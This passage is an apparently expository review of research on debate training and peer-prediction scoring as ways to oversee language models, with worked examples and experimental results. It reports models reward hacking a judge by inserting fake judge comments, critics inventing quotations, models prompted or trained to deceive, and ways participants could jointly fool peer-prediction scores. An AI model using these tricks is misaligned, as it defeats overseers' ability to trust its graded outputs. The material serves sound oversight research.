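Debate might protect a frozen judge by giving the model an opponent with an incentive to expose its tricks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters on reading-comprehension questions made judges more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could also stop the decline during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.

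The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. In debate, the model wrote a solution as Alice and then attacked it as Bob. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution and acted as an ordinary grader.

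Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Its verdicts bore less and less relation to the truth, and Alice's accuracy fell even as her reward rose. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop these tricks.

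| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true labels. The two-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several answers to one question as independent. Under debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

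But Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. They think judge hacking (reward hacking aimed at a debate judge) is probably the default outcome when nothing restrains the debaters. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the cap prevents Bob from explaining them fully.

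Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest critic. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned a reward only when Alice lost. Late in training, he rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the standard judge.

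Another test suggests that the judge, rather than Bob's ability, limited debate. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when the researchers trained him on true labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained debaters on mathematics against a weaker judge. Alice's answers improved, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues, who used harder problems and more capable models, suggest that the mathematics was too easy. The starting model could already solve and judge most of it, so Wells and colleagues weakened the model by shortening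 its reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the researchers with the better result. The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Bob exploited the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment too, until they limited his words.

It is also unclear how much Bob needs to learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found almost no advantage in improving the critic along with the model that answers. Instead of training either model, they sampled several responses and kept the ones that did best with the judge. This applies less optimization pressure than training, which may make a fixed critic's job easier. They also found that extra rounds of debate made judge hacking less severe.

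All of these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether a judge was right. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to reject when no calculation can settle the question. Their judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether each step was. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so even after finding a mistake in her reasoning, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. That removes some of the advantage that debate should give a weak judge.

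### Juries

A debater that can learn one judge's weaknesses might find several judges harder to fool. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors in a judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this danger. For example, if a trick fools only two of seven jurors, the majority vote goes against the debater, so training doesn't reward the debater for using it. The eight verdicts in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues came from a single model, not a diverse jury.

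Carro and colleagues tested juries of people by combining individual verdicts. A simple vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. A vote that gave more weight to more confident judges was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Most of the gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the same conditions were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Compared with that, the simple vote added only about one percentage point and the weighted vote about four. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again made almost no difference.

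Panels of models gained less. The researchers gave each panel a narrow majority, such as two to one, of judges with either the right or the wrong belief. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the panel's vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Seven copies did no better than three. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority sometimes abandoned the right answer during discussion.

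Discussion among copies of the same model also favoured wrong answers. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held a mistaken belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies.

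The models also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, the setup closest to the jury that Voudouris and colleagues have in mind. No one had trained the debaters to look for weaknesses that most of the jurors share.

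## How peer prediction scores answers, and what its guarantees assume

Peer prediction scores participants' answers only by how they relate to one another. Nobody decides which answer is right, so there is no judge whose weaknesses a participant can exploit, as a debater can in debate. Economists first developed this idea to get honest opinions from people.

### From product ratings to a predictor

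Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. It pays product reviewers according to how well each review predicts someone else's. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) illustrates the method with a product that has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise poor. A good product satisfies 80% of its buyers and a poor one 10%, so before anyone tries the product, a buyer has a 59% chance of being satisfied. A satisfied buyer has some evidence that the product is good and should put the next buyer's chance of being satisfied at 76%. A dissatisfied buyer should put it at 34%.

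The organiser converts each review into one of these forecasts and scores it against another buyer's review. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that other review. This scoring rule is strictly proper, so forecasters get the highest average score only by stating exactly what they believe. A satisfied buyer averages −0.55 by reporting satisfaction and −0.92 by reporting dissatisfaction. The organiser can add a constant to every payment so that nobody loses money.

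The organiser must know all the probabilities in advance to make these conversions. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular, because past ratings are reliable only if people were already honest without the payments. Buyers can also earn more if they all claim to be satisfied, whatever they think of the product. Each then scores −0.27, compared with an average of −0.58 for honesty. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) cites an online experiment in which people did this.

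In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. In his Bayesian Truth Serum, people give their own answer and forecast how common each answer will be. An answer earns more if it is more common than forecast. For example, if 40% of the others give an answer and a randomly chosen participant forecast 30%, the answer earns ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. People also earn more for accurate forecasts. But Prelec's guarantee holds only as the number of people grows without limit, and it assumes their answers all follow the same statistical pattern.

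Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism needs only three people and one question. Suppose Bob and Carol grade an essay, and Alice predicts Carol's mark before and after seeing Bob's. Bob's payment depends on how much his mark improves Alice's prediction. The three can have different standards, but they must have a common prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the marks are distributed before any of them knows their own mark. Each then does best by being honest if the others are.

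### Scoring a language model's answer

Qiu and colleagues, who adapted this method to language models, introduce the idea in conference slides with a puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many turns does it make before it returns to its starting point? The correct answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. According to the slides, the puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, and the question's author got it wrong.

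Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to expect a 4. A person who can't solve the puzzle could therefore try to identify the better solver by asking each participant to predict the other's answer. But participants who are paid for their predictions could predict carefully and still answer at random. The slides propose asking participants only for their answers and using a separate predictor to work out what one answer implies about another.

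In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The score is negative if the source's answer made the target's less probable. The algorithm repeats this for every pairing and every predictor, so n participants and m predictors need about n²m rounds. A participant earns nothing as a target. But it gives one answer without knowing which role it will have, so it can't give an honest answer as the source and a different one as the target.

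To get these probabilities, Qiu and colleagues give the predictor a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question and Alice's answer. The software calculates the probability the predictor assigns to Bob's actual answer, one token at a time, rather than asking the predictor to state it in words. It then repeats the calculation with a prompt that leaves Alice out.

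The calculation covers the whole answer, so most of the score can come from the reasoning and wording rather than the conclusion. If Bob's answer has 400 tokens and seeing Alice's answer makes each one 1% more probable, this adds 400 × ln(1.01), or about 4.0, to Alice's score. Raising the probability of a final multiple-choice letter from 25% to 90% adds only 1.3. Qiu and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to evaluate the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

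### Two participants who are right 80% of the time

Suppose two participants answer questions that each have two equally likely answers. Each participant is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the predictor gives each of the target's possible answers a probability of 50%. Afterwards, it gives 68% to the answer that matches the source's and 32% to the other.

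The source therefore earns ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.307, when the two agree, and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.446, when they disagree. Its average score is

0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 = 0.066 nats.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The table shows what happens to the source's score if participants stop being honest.

| Participants' reports | How often they agree | Source's average score |
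|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 0.066 |
| Source answers at random, target honest | 50% | −0.069 |
| Source reverses its answers, target honest | 32% | −0.205 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 0.066 |

A participant who lies alone scores lower on average, but if both participants reverse their answers and the predictor takes this into account, each scores as well as before. In this symmetrical example, their scores hold up even if the predictor doesn't account for the reversal, because the two still agree 68% of the time. The score therefore can't distinguish the truth from a consistent relabelling of it. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that every method that learns about the participants only from their reports has this limit.

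The score also can't rank two participants if the predictor's probabilities are exact. By Bayes' rule,

log Pr(t | s) − log Pr(t) = log Pr(s | t) − log Pr(s),

so each participant helps to predict the other equally well. When one reverses its answers, its honest partner also averages −0.205. This conflicts with the intuition behind the circle puzzle, in which the better solver can predict the worse one but not the reverse. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often distinguishes an honest participant from a deceptive one even when there are only two. If so, the difference must come from something outside this ideal case, such as errors in the predictor's probabilities or the extra examples it sees alongside the source's answer.

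A third participant can break the tie. If two participants are honest and the third reverses its answers, the honest ones average −0.069 and the third averages −0.205. Scores can also differ between honest participants if some are more accurate. If two are right 80% of the time and a third only 60%, the more accurate pair average 0.037 and the third averages 0.007. A participant's score therefore depends on who else is taking part.

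The main algorithm, as printed, also pairs each participant with itself. The proofs leave these pairs out, which is necessary for the guarantee to hold. An answer predicts itself perfectly, so a self-pairing would score 2.3 nats for an answer with a 10% prior probability and only 0.1 for one with a 90% probability. A participant could then score higher by giving rare answers than by giving honest ones.

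### What Theorem 1 guarantees

In Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues, participant i's private answer, Aᵢ*, is what it actually believes. An honest participant reports Aᵢ*, and a deceptive one reports σ(Aᵢ*), where σ is some rule for changing the answer. Under the theorem, if all participants and predictors have the same prior, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own behaviour. Under the same condition, no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

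The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. For a source's answer S and a target's answer T, it is

I(S; T) = Σ Pr(s, t) log[Pr(s, t) / (Pr(s) Pr(t))],

where the sum covers every pair of possible answers. If everyone is honest, this is the source's average score from that target.

If one participant distorts its answer while the predictor still expects honesty, the predictor will use the probabilities that belong to a different private answer. Under the logarithmic rule, incorrect probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones. In the 80% example, they lower that participant's average score by 0.271 nats.

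Suppose that all the participants distort their answers and the predictor learns the new pattern. Their average scores then equal the mutual information between the distorted answers. Distortion can't increase mutual information, because a distorted answer can't reveal anything that the original didn't. This is called the data processing inequality. For example, if every participant always says "yes", the answers reveal nothing and everyone scores zero.

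This argument covers the participants but not the predictor. The scheme scores a predictor by adding the logarithms of its two probabilities, so the predictor does best when answers are easy to predict. In the 80% example, it averages −1.32 per round if everyone is honest and zero if everyone always says "yes", so the theorem's claim about maximum payoffs fails for the predictor. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid part of this problem by subtracting the logarithm of the initial prediction from the source's payment three times rather than once, which makes the total paid to all parties highest when everyone is honest. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to get steadier evaluation scores, and acknowledge that they lost this property.

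For the guarantee to apply and give a reason to prefer honesty, the following conditions have to hold:

- **Common prior.** All the parties have the same beliefs about how private answers are distributed and how they are related.
- **Informative private answers.** Different private answers must lead to different predictions about other participants. If answers B and C have the same implications for everyone else, a participant loses nothing by swapping them. If the participants' answers are completely independent, every report earns zero on average.
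- **One deviation at a time.** The equilibrium result compares honesty with a lie told by a single participant while everyone else stays honest. It doesn't say what happens when several change their behaviour together.
- **An exact predictor.** The predictor must report the exact probability of the target's answer, both with and without the source's.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that participants do best by reporting their private answers, which may be sincere mistakes. The data processing inequality also applies only to distortions of those private answers, so participants could still coordinate on another signal unrelated to the truth.

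### Information that earns nothing

Peer prediction may not reward a very capable model for reporting what a developer most wants to learn from it. If Alice knows something that has no bearing on what the other participants or the predictor know, she gains nothing by reporting it. For example, if she alone notices an error in a proof, and noticing it tells her nothing about what the others will say, mentioning it won't make their answers easier to predict.

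Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows about the error. In their slides, they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. It also works less well for a model far ahead of the rest, which may have good reason to think nobody else has noticed the error.

The guarantee also concerns average scores, but a developer may use the scores differently. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that standard guarantees assume each extra point is worth the same to a participant. That assumption fails if an employer pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold. It may also fail in Qiu and colleagues' training method, which keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question.

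Suppose each of two participants has a 10% chance of giving a certain answer, which rises to 50% if the other gives it. An honest participant scores 0.063 nats on average. One that always gives the rare answer averages −0.368 nats, but its chance of the highest possible score, 1.61 nats, doubles from 5% to 10%. A developer who rewards only the top scores may therefore encourage participants to always give the rare answer, even though doing so lowers their average score.

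Zhang and colleagues' simplest remedy is to turn each score into a lottery for a fixed prize, where a higher score gives a better chance of winning. Participants then have the best chance of winning if they answer honestly. But the lottery adds noise, so the developer needs to ask more questions to tell a careful participant from a careless one.

### What the predictor has to know

Peer prediction shifts much of the trust from a grader to the predictor. To predict one strong model's proof from another's, the predictor would have to account for which mistakes each model tends to make, which arguments each uses most often and how often the two agree.

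The predictor's own scores are higher on average when it is honest about this. In the 80% example, a predictor that believes the participants will agree 68% of the time averages −0.63 on its second prediction if it reports 68%, and −0.81 if it claims 90%. This incentive matters only if the predictor responds to its scores, and Qiu and colleagues didn't use those scores in their experiments. They assumed that small models would report honestly, citing evidence that weaker models tend not to deceive. They suggest using the scores as a training reward if developers can no longer trust even weak models.

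A scoring rule can't correct a predictor's errors, so a predictor that is only roughly right about how answers are related may still reward lies. In the product example, the correct probability that the next buyer is satisfied is 76% after a satisfied review and 34% after a dissatisfied one. Suppose the predictor instead uses 99% and 60%, which is overconfident but still correctly higher after a satisfied review. A satisfied buyer who tells the truth then averages −1.09, because the predictor is badly wrong whenever the next buyer is dissatisfied. A satisfied buyer who claims to be dissatisfied gets a better average score, −0.61.

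The predictor's probabilities don't always need to be exact. In the 80% example, honest answers score higher on average than reversed ones whenever the predictor rates agreement between participants as more likely than disagreement. But if it gives agreement only a 40% chance, an honest source averages −0.093 and one that reverses its answers averages 0.053. The theorem doesn't establish how large the predictor's errors can be before honesty stops being the better strategy.

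Schoenebeck and Yu considered replacing the human predictor with a learning algorithm. In the version that pays the source, the algorithm must be able to improve its prediction from a single participant's report. They also designed a version that pays the target, in which the improved prediction can draw on everyone else's reports. They think this version may be more robust when an algorithm makes the predictions, because one report may be too little for it to use. Qiu and colleagues use the version that pays the source.

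An algorithm also needs to be given the question. Schoenebeck and Yu imagine two film critics who agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies. An algorithm given only their ratings can't tell whether to expect agreement on a new film. The predictor in Qiu and colleagues' scheme is given the question, but a weak predictor may not understand it well enough to tell whether to expect agreement.

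Qiu and colleagues' case that predictors can be less capable than the participants rests on their experiments. They claim that their formal analysis also supports this, but their theorems require the predictor to supply exact probabilities, which a weak model cannot do for a strong model's answers. In their slides, they acknowledge that a human predictor would not have the same prior as a superhuman model.

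### Replacing the common prior with a crowd

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a common prior the biggest barrier to practical use, since models learn from different data. If beliefs differ, a participant may gain by tailoring its answer to one predictor's mistaken beliefs. Theorem 2 instead assumes a large group whose members' priors are drawn independently from one population, so a lie that exploits one predictor's beliefs should do badly with others.

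The theorem limits how much beliefs can vary:

- I₀ is the largest change, in nats, that one participant's answer can make to the log-probability of another's.
- L₀ is the largest difference, also in nats, between two parties' log-probabilities for the same answer.

If both are 1, neither change nor disagreement can alter a probability by more than a factor of about 2.72. With m predictors, n participants and |𝒜| possible answers, the theorem requires

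m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ].

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no party can gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest. This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1's, because it allows small gains from lying and doesn't ensure that honesty scores higher than other equilibria.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 320 × ln(100), so the scheme needs about 1,474 participants and as many predictors, or about 3.2 billion rounds for each question. It also allows a participant to gain up to 0.1 nats by lying, which is more than the 0.066 nats an honest participant earns in the 80% example.

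Free text requires far more participants and predictors. Qiu and colleagues give the example of an answer space containing every string of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 1.6 million participants and as many predictors. But those numbers would change too, since I₀ is already about 4 if one answer makes each of another's 400 tokens 1% more probable. The paper's training experiment used four participants and one predictor.

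The required numbers may be even larger, because the appendix's proof refers to ε² where the theorem has ε. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average and normally requires a sample that grows with 1/ε². With ε² throughout, the four-answer example would need about 18,000 participants and as many predictors instead of 1,474.

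Theorem 2 also applies to a slightly different algorithm, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms. Qiu and colleagues expect the original algorithm to work well enough in practice. Independent sampling of priors is probably the harder condition to meet. A developer can run a thousand copies of one model, but they would all have the same prior.

### Mechanisms with other assumptions

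Witkowski and Parkes avoid assuming a common prior by asking each person for two forecasts. A buyer says how likely another buyer is to be satisfied, once before using the product and again afterwards. If her forecast rises from 59% to 76%, the organiser infers that she was satisfied. Only her own beliefs matter, so other buyers can start from different priors, and the organiser doesn't need to know any of them.

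In another version, the buyer makes one forecast beforehand and then says whether she was satisfied. This is easier for her, but the organiser must know a minimum amount by which her experience would change her forecast. Both versions work only for questions with two possible answers, and only if the organiser can get a forecast before the person sees the evidence. For a paper under review, Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking the reviewer once after seeing the title and abstract and again after seeing the whole paper. A developer could ask a model in the same way whether a proof is valid, but could not use either version to score a free-form proof.

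Other mechanisms use many similar questions instead of forecasts. One of these, correlated agreement, is the basis of the earlier method for catching raters who copy a language model. It adds a point for a match on the same question and subtracts one for a match across different questions. In the 80% example, Alice averages 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 by being honest and zero by always saying "yes". These methods assume that the questions come from the same distribution and that each participant treats them all alike. That assumption may fail if Alice knows something about a particular question, such as that most reviewers dislike the topic of a paper she likes.

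With answers to many similar questions, peer prediction can also estimate accuracy rather than just reward agreement. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) scores each participant against a peer's answers and corrects for the peer's estimated error rate. Suppose a participant agrees with a peer 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the peer is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the participant must also be right 80% of the time. But they would also agree 68% of the time if both had reversed their answers and were right only 20% of the time.

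To tell these cases apart, Liu and colleagues need to know from an outside source whether most of the true answers are "yes". If 70% are, honest participants who are right 80% of the time will say "yes" to 62% of the questions, and participants who reverse their answers will say it to 38%. This doesn't help when the two answers are equally likely, as in the original 80% example. A developer could instead include a few questions with known answers, provided participants don't recognise those questions and answer them differently. On 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues' method estimated people's accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did.

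*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, September 2026) replaces peers with independent reruns of a single model, so a developer might not need peers at all. The system keeps one answer and counts how many reruns on the same question it takes to get a matching answer, then how many runs on new, randomly chosen questions it takes. If the first rerun on the same question matches but it takes four new questions to get a match, the model's score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. In general, the score is higher when the answer is easy to reproduce on the same question but rare on others.

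On average, this score equals the mutual information between the question and the model's answer. Comparing the model with a peer usually understates it, because the peer makes mistakes too. If each question is a single fair bit and the model reports it correctly 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.193 nats between the model's answer and the question, but only 0.066 nats between the model's answer and that of an equally accurate peer. A separate party, which Robertson calls the critic, decides which answers count as the same. Honest reporting by the model and a good choice by the critic form an equilibrium.

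Removing peers introduces the assumptions that the model behaves the same way on every rerun and has no memory of earlier ones. The number of reruns has no fixed limit, though the average is at most five when there are two possible answers. A model that consistently reverses its answers still scores no lower. The score also doesn't require an answer to address the question. A model that repeated each question word for word would earn the highest possible score, because its output would show exactly which question it was given.

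## How peer prediction has performed on language models

The guarantees of peer prediction require exact probabilities, which a weak predictor can't supply, so only experiments can show whether the scores are useful. Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions with known answers, so they could compare the scores with those answers afterwards.

### The questions, the models and the lies

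The researchers combined seven existing question sets into 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They reworded the questions so participants had to answer in free text, and they did not use the answer key for scoring. A typical answer was several hundred words long, most of it reasoning.

Nearly all the participants were open models from 2024. The predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The smallest, SmolLM-135M, is far too small to solve most of the questions itself.

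Qiu and colleagues created most of the deceptive participants by telling a model to give false but extremely convincing answers, then using another prompt to remove any caveats that revealed the deception. The honest participants in the main tests were copies of the same model with an ordinary prompt, so differences in ability could not explain differences in score.

This tests a fairly crude kind of lying. A model that has to be wrong about everything will usually change its whole argument, and the predictor scores every token of the answer. A deceptive model that altered only one step of a 400-token proof would lose credit on a few tokens and keep it on the rest.

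### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore it. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question, and SmolLM-135M was the only predictor. The researchers built 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and used direct preference optimisation to train the fine-tuned model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

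The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when a grader chose the pairs, whether the grader was SmolLM-135M or Mistral 7B, which is about 50 times larger.

Three of the four participants were honest, however, so a method that only picked out the participant that differed from the rest would also have produced useful pairs, and the training comparison did not include one. The model was also recovering an ability it already had. The same training hardly changed the accuracy of an undamaged Llama, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction can teach a model anything new.

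Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reward is robust against optimisation pressure. But they collected and scored the answers before training began, so the model could not try new answers on the predictor and learn which ones the predictor overrated, whereas models in the debate experiments did this with the judge.

### Small predictors and large participants

To measure resistance to deception, the researchers checked how well a participant's score predicted whether it was honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the researchers used six predictors. Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive participants better as the size gap between participant and predictor grew. It still worked when the participant was more than 100 times the predictor's size.

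Graders showed the opposite trend. Against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than random guessing, so they tended to favour the deceptive model. When the size gap was large, SmolLM-135M used as a predictor outperformed a 7B model used as a grader.

Peer prediction also improved with more participants and more predictors. Combining predictors worked best when each was weighted in inverse proportion to its size.

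The graders might have done better if they could have reasoned at length and seen the same history as the predictor. They could reply only with a whole number from 1 to 10, although longer reasoning improved grading in the competition mathematics tests described earlier. The predictor's prompt also included earlier answers from both participants, which the graders did not see. Giving the graders up to six marked examples made little difference to the comparison.

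Peer prediction required a moderate amount of extra computing. Scoring two 8B participants with a 7B predictor on the full question set took 20 to 80 GPU hours, while grading one 8B participant took 10 to 30.

### Testing the juror explanation

Qiu and colleagues explain the benefit of a weak predictor by comparing it to a juror who hears an informant's testimony. The testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on it, so honest testimony helps a lot and deceptive testimony does a lot of harm.

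Suppose a strong predictor gives the target's answer a probability of 90% on its own, 95% after seeing an honest source's answer and 80% after seeing a deceptive source's answer. The honest source scores 0.17 nats more than the deceptive one. If a weak predictor's corresponding probabilities are 25%, 70% and 10%, the difference is 1.95 nats.

If this were the main cause, smaller predictors should do better with the same participants. We can check this with a test from the paper. An honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, and the researchers counted how often the honest copy scored higher. The table averages their results over six participant models.

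| Predictor | Honest copy scored higher, average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 73% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 53% | 67% |

Smaller predictors did not consistently perform better. One of the two largest predictors did best, and the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did worst. With Qwen2.5 7B as the participant, that 3B predictor favoured the honest copy only 44.3% of the time, which is below chance. With the same participant, the Qwen predictors on either side of it in size favoured the honest copy 77% and 74% of the time.

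The honest copy won more often when the predictor was smaller than the participant, averaging 73% of the time, compared with 65% when the predictor was the same size or larger. But part of this difference may come from the participant's own size. Honest copies won about 70% of the time among participants with at least 1.5 billion parameters and only 61% among the smallest, perhaps because a tiny model's honest answers are often wrong too. A larger participant widens the capability gap but also gives better honest answers, so the gap itself may not be the cause.

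The theory doesn't explain these results either, because exact probabilities would give both copies the same average score. Answer length could contribute to the honest copy's advantage, because the score adds up changes over every token of the other participant's answer. The score of whichever copy has to predict the longer answer can therefore rise or fall by more. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much length matters.

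A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by its size. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The developer must then trust that a predictor that works on those questions will also work on questions nobody can check.

### Detecting correct answers

An honest participant can still be wrong, so the researchers also checked whether higher-scoring answers were more often correct. They used participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and calculated the correlation between answers' scores and whether they were correct.

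| Size of predictor or grader | Peer prediction | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction did better than grading with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. The 7B grader had the best result overall. With a 7B predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones.

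These correlations are weak. If half the answers are correct and the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a correlation of 0.195 means a correct answer outscores an incorrect one about 61% of the time. The 7B grader's 0.238 corresponds to 64%, and the 7B predictor's −0.160 to 41%.

Qiu and colleagues point out that this kind of correlation is low whenever one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. This explains at most part of the weakness, because a scorer that separated right from wrong perfectly would still reach about 0.8 under the same assumptions about the overall spread of scores. It also cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

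The results look better when scores are averaged over many questions. With Mistral 7B as the predictor, Llama 3.1 405B usually scored higher than the 70B version, which usually scored higher than the 8B version. Across domains, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. This supports using peer prediction to compare models over thousands of questions, because errors on single questions partly cancel out. A developer who uses the scores to choose between two answers to the same question doesn't get that benefit.

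Averages also hide large differences between subjects. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The figures for individual subjects may rest on few data points. The paper counts 123 domains in science and technology and 132 outside them. The total of 255 is three times 85, so the paper seems to have counted each of 85 domains once for each of the three Llama models.

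Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because models' prior beliefs differ less there. The amount of reasoning in an answer may also matter. Two models that solve an equation correctly will share several intermediate steps, whereas an answer about a minor historical fact may contain little to compare except the fact itself.

### When half the participants lie

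Honest participants were never outnumbered in the main experiments, so Qiu and colleagues also ran four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive.

With Mistral 7B as the predictor, the honest copies scored higher when there was one liar, but the liars scored higher when there were two or three. The liars had not coordinated and shared only the model and the instruction to deceive.

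With SmolLM 360M as the predictor, honest copies still scored higher when half the participants lied, but the results were mixed when three of the four did. Even with three liars, a participant would generally score higher by switching from lying to honesty while the others stayed as they were. An honest participant could therefore score lower than the liars but higher than if it had lied too. This helps if the score is meant to influence a participant's behaviour, but a developer who picks the top scorer may still pick a liar.

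We would expect the reverse from the juror explanation, because a predictor that relies more on testimony should be easier for a group of liars to mislead. The better result may have little to do with size, since Mistral 7B was also a poor predictor in the two-participant test, while the Qwen model of the same size was the best. Repeating the four-participant test with Qwen predictors of several sizes would help show whether size matters.

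Because copies of a model resemble one another, the scores in these experiments might only measure how closely an answer resembles the majority's. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran honest and deceptive versions of three models from different companies, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. With three honest and three deceptive participants, small predictors still had the advantage. Equal numbers rule out a simple majority effect, but the side whose answers are more alike can still win. That is usually the honest side, since a question tends to have one right answer and many wrong ones. Honest participants would lose this advantage if the deceptive ones all gave the same wrong answer.

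The researchers also tested a model that had not simply been told to lie. They compared MisleadLM, which earlier researchers had trained with human feedback and found to mislead raters, with Llama 2 7B, the model it was made from. Weaker predictors again did well. This test is more realistic than prompting a model to lie, although bugs later found in MisleadLM's training make it a doubtful example of ordinary human feedback. The researchers counted MisleadLM as deceptive and Llama 2 as honest, so the result shows that the scores can be used to tell the two models apart, but not that they can be used to identify MisleadLM's false answers.

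### Asking whether two answers share a source

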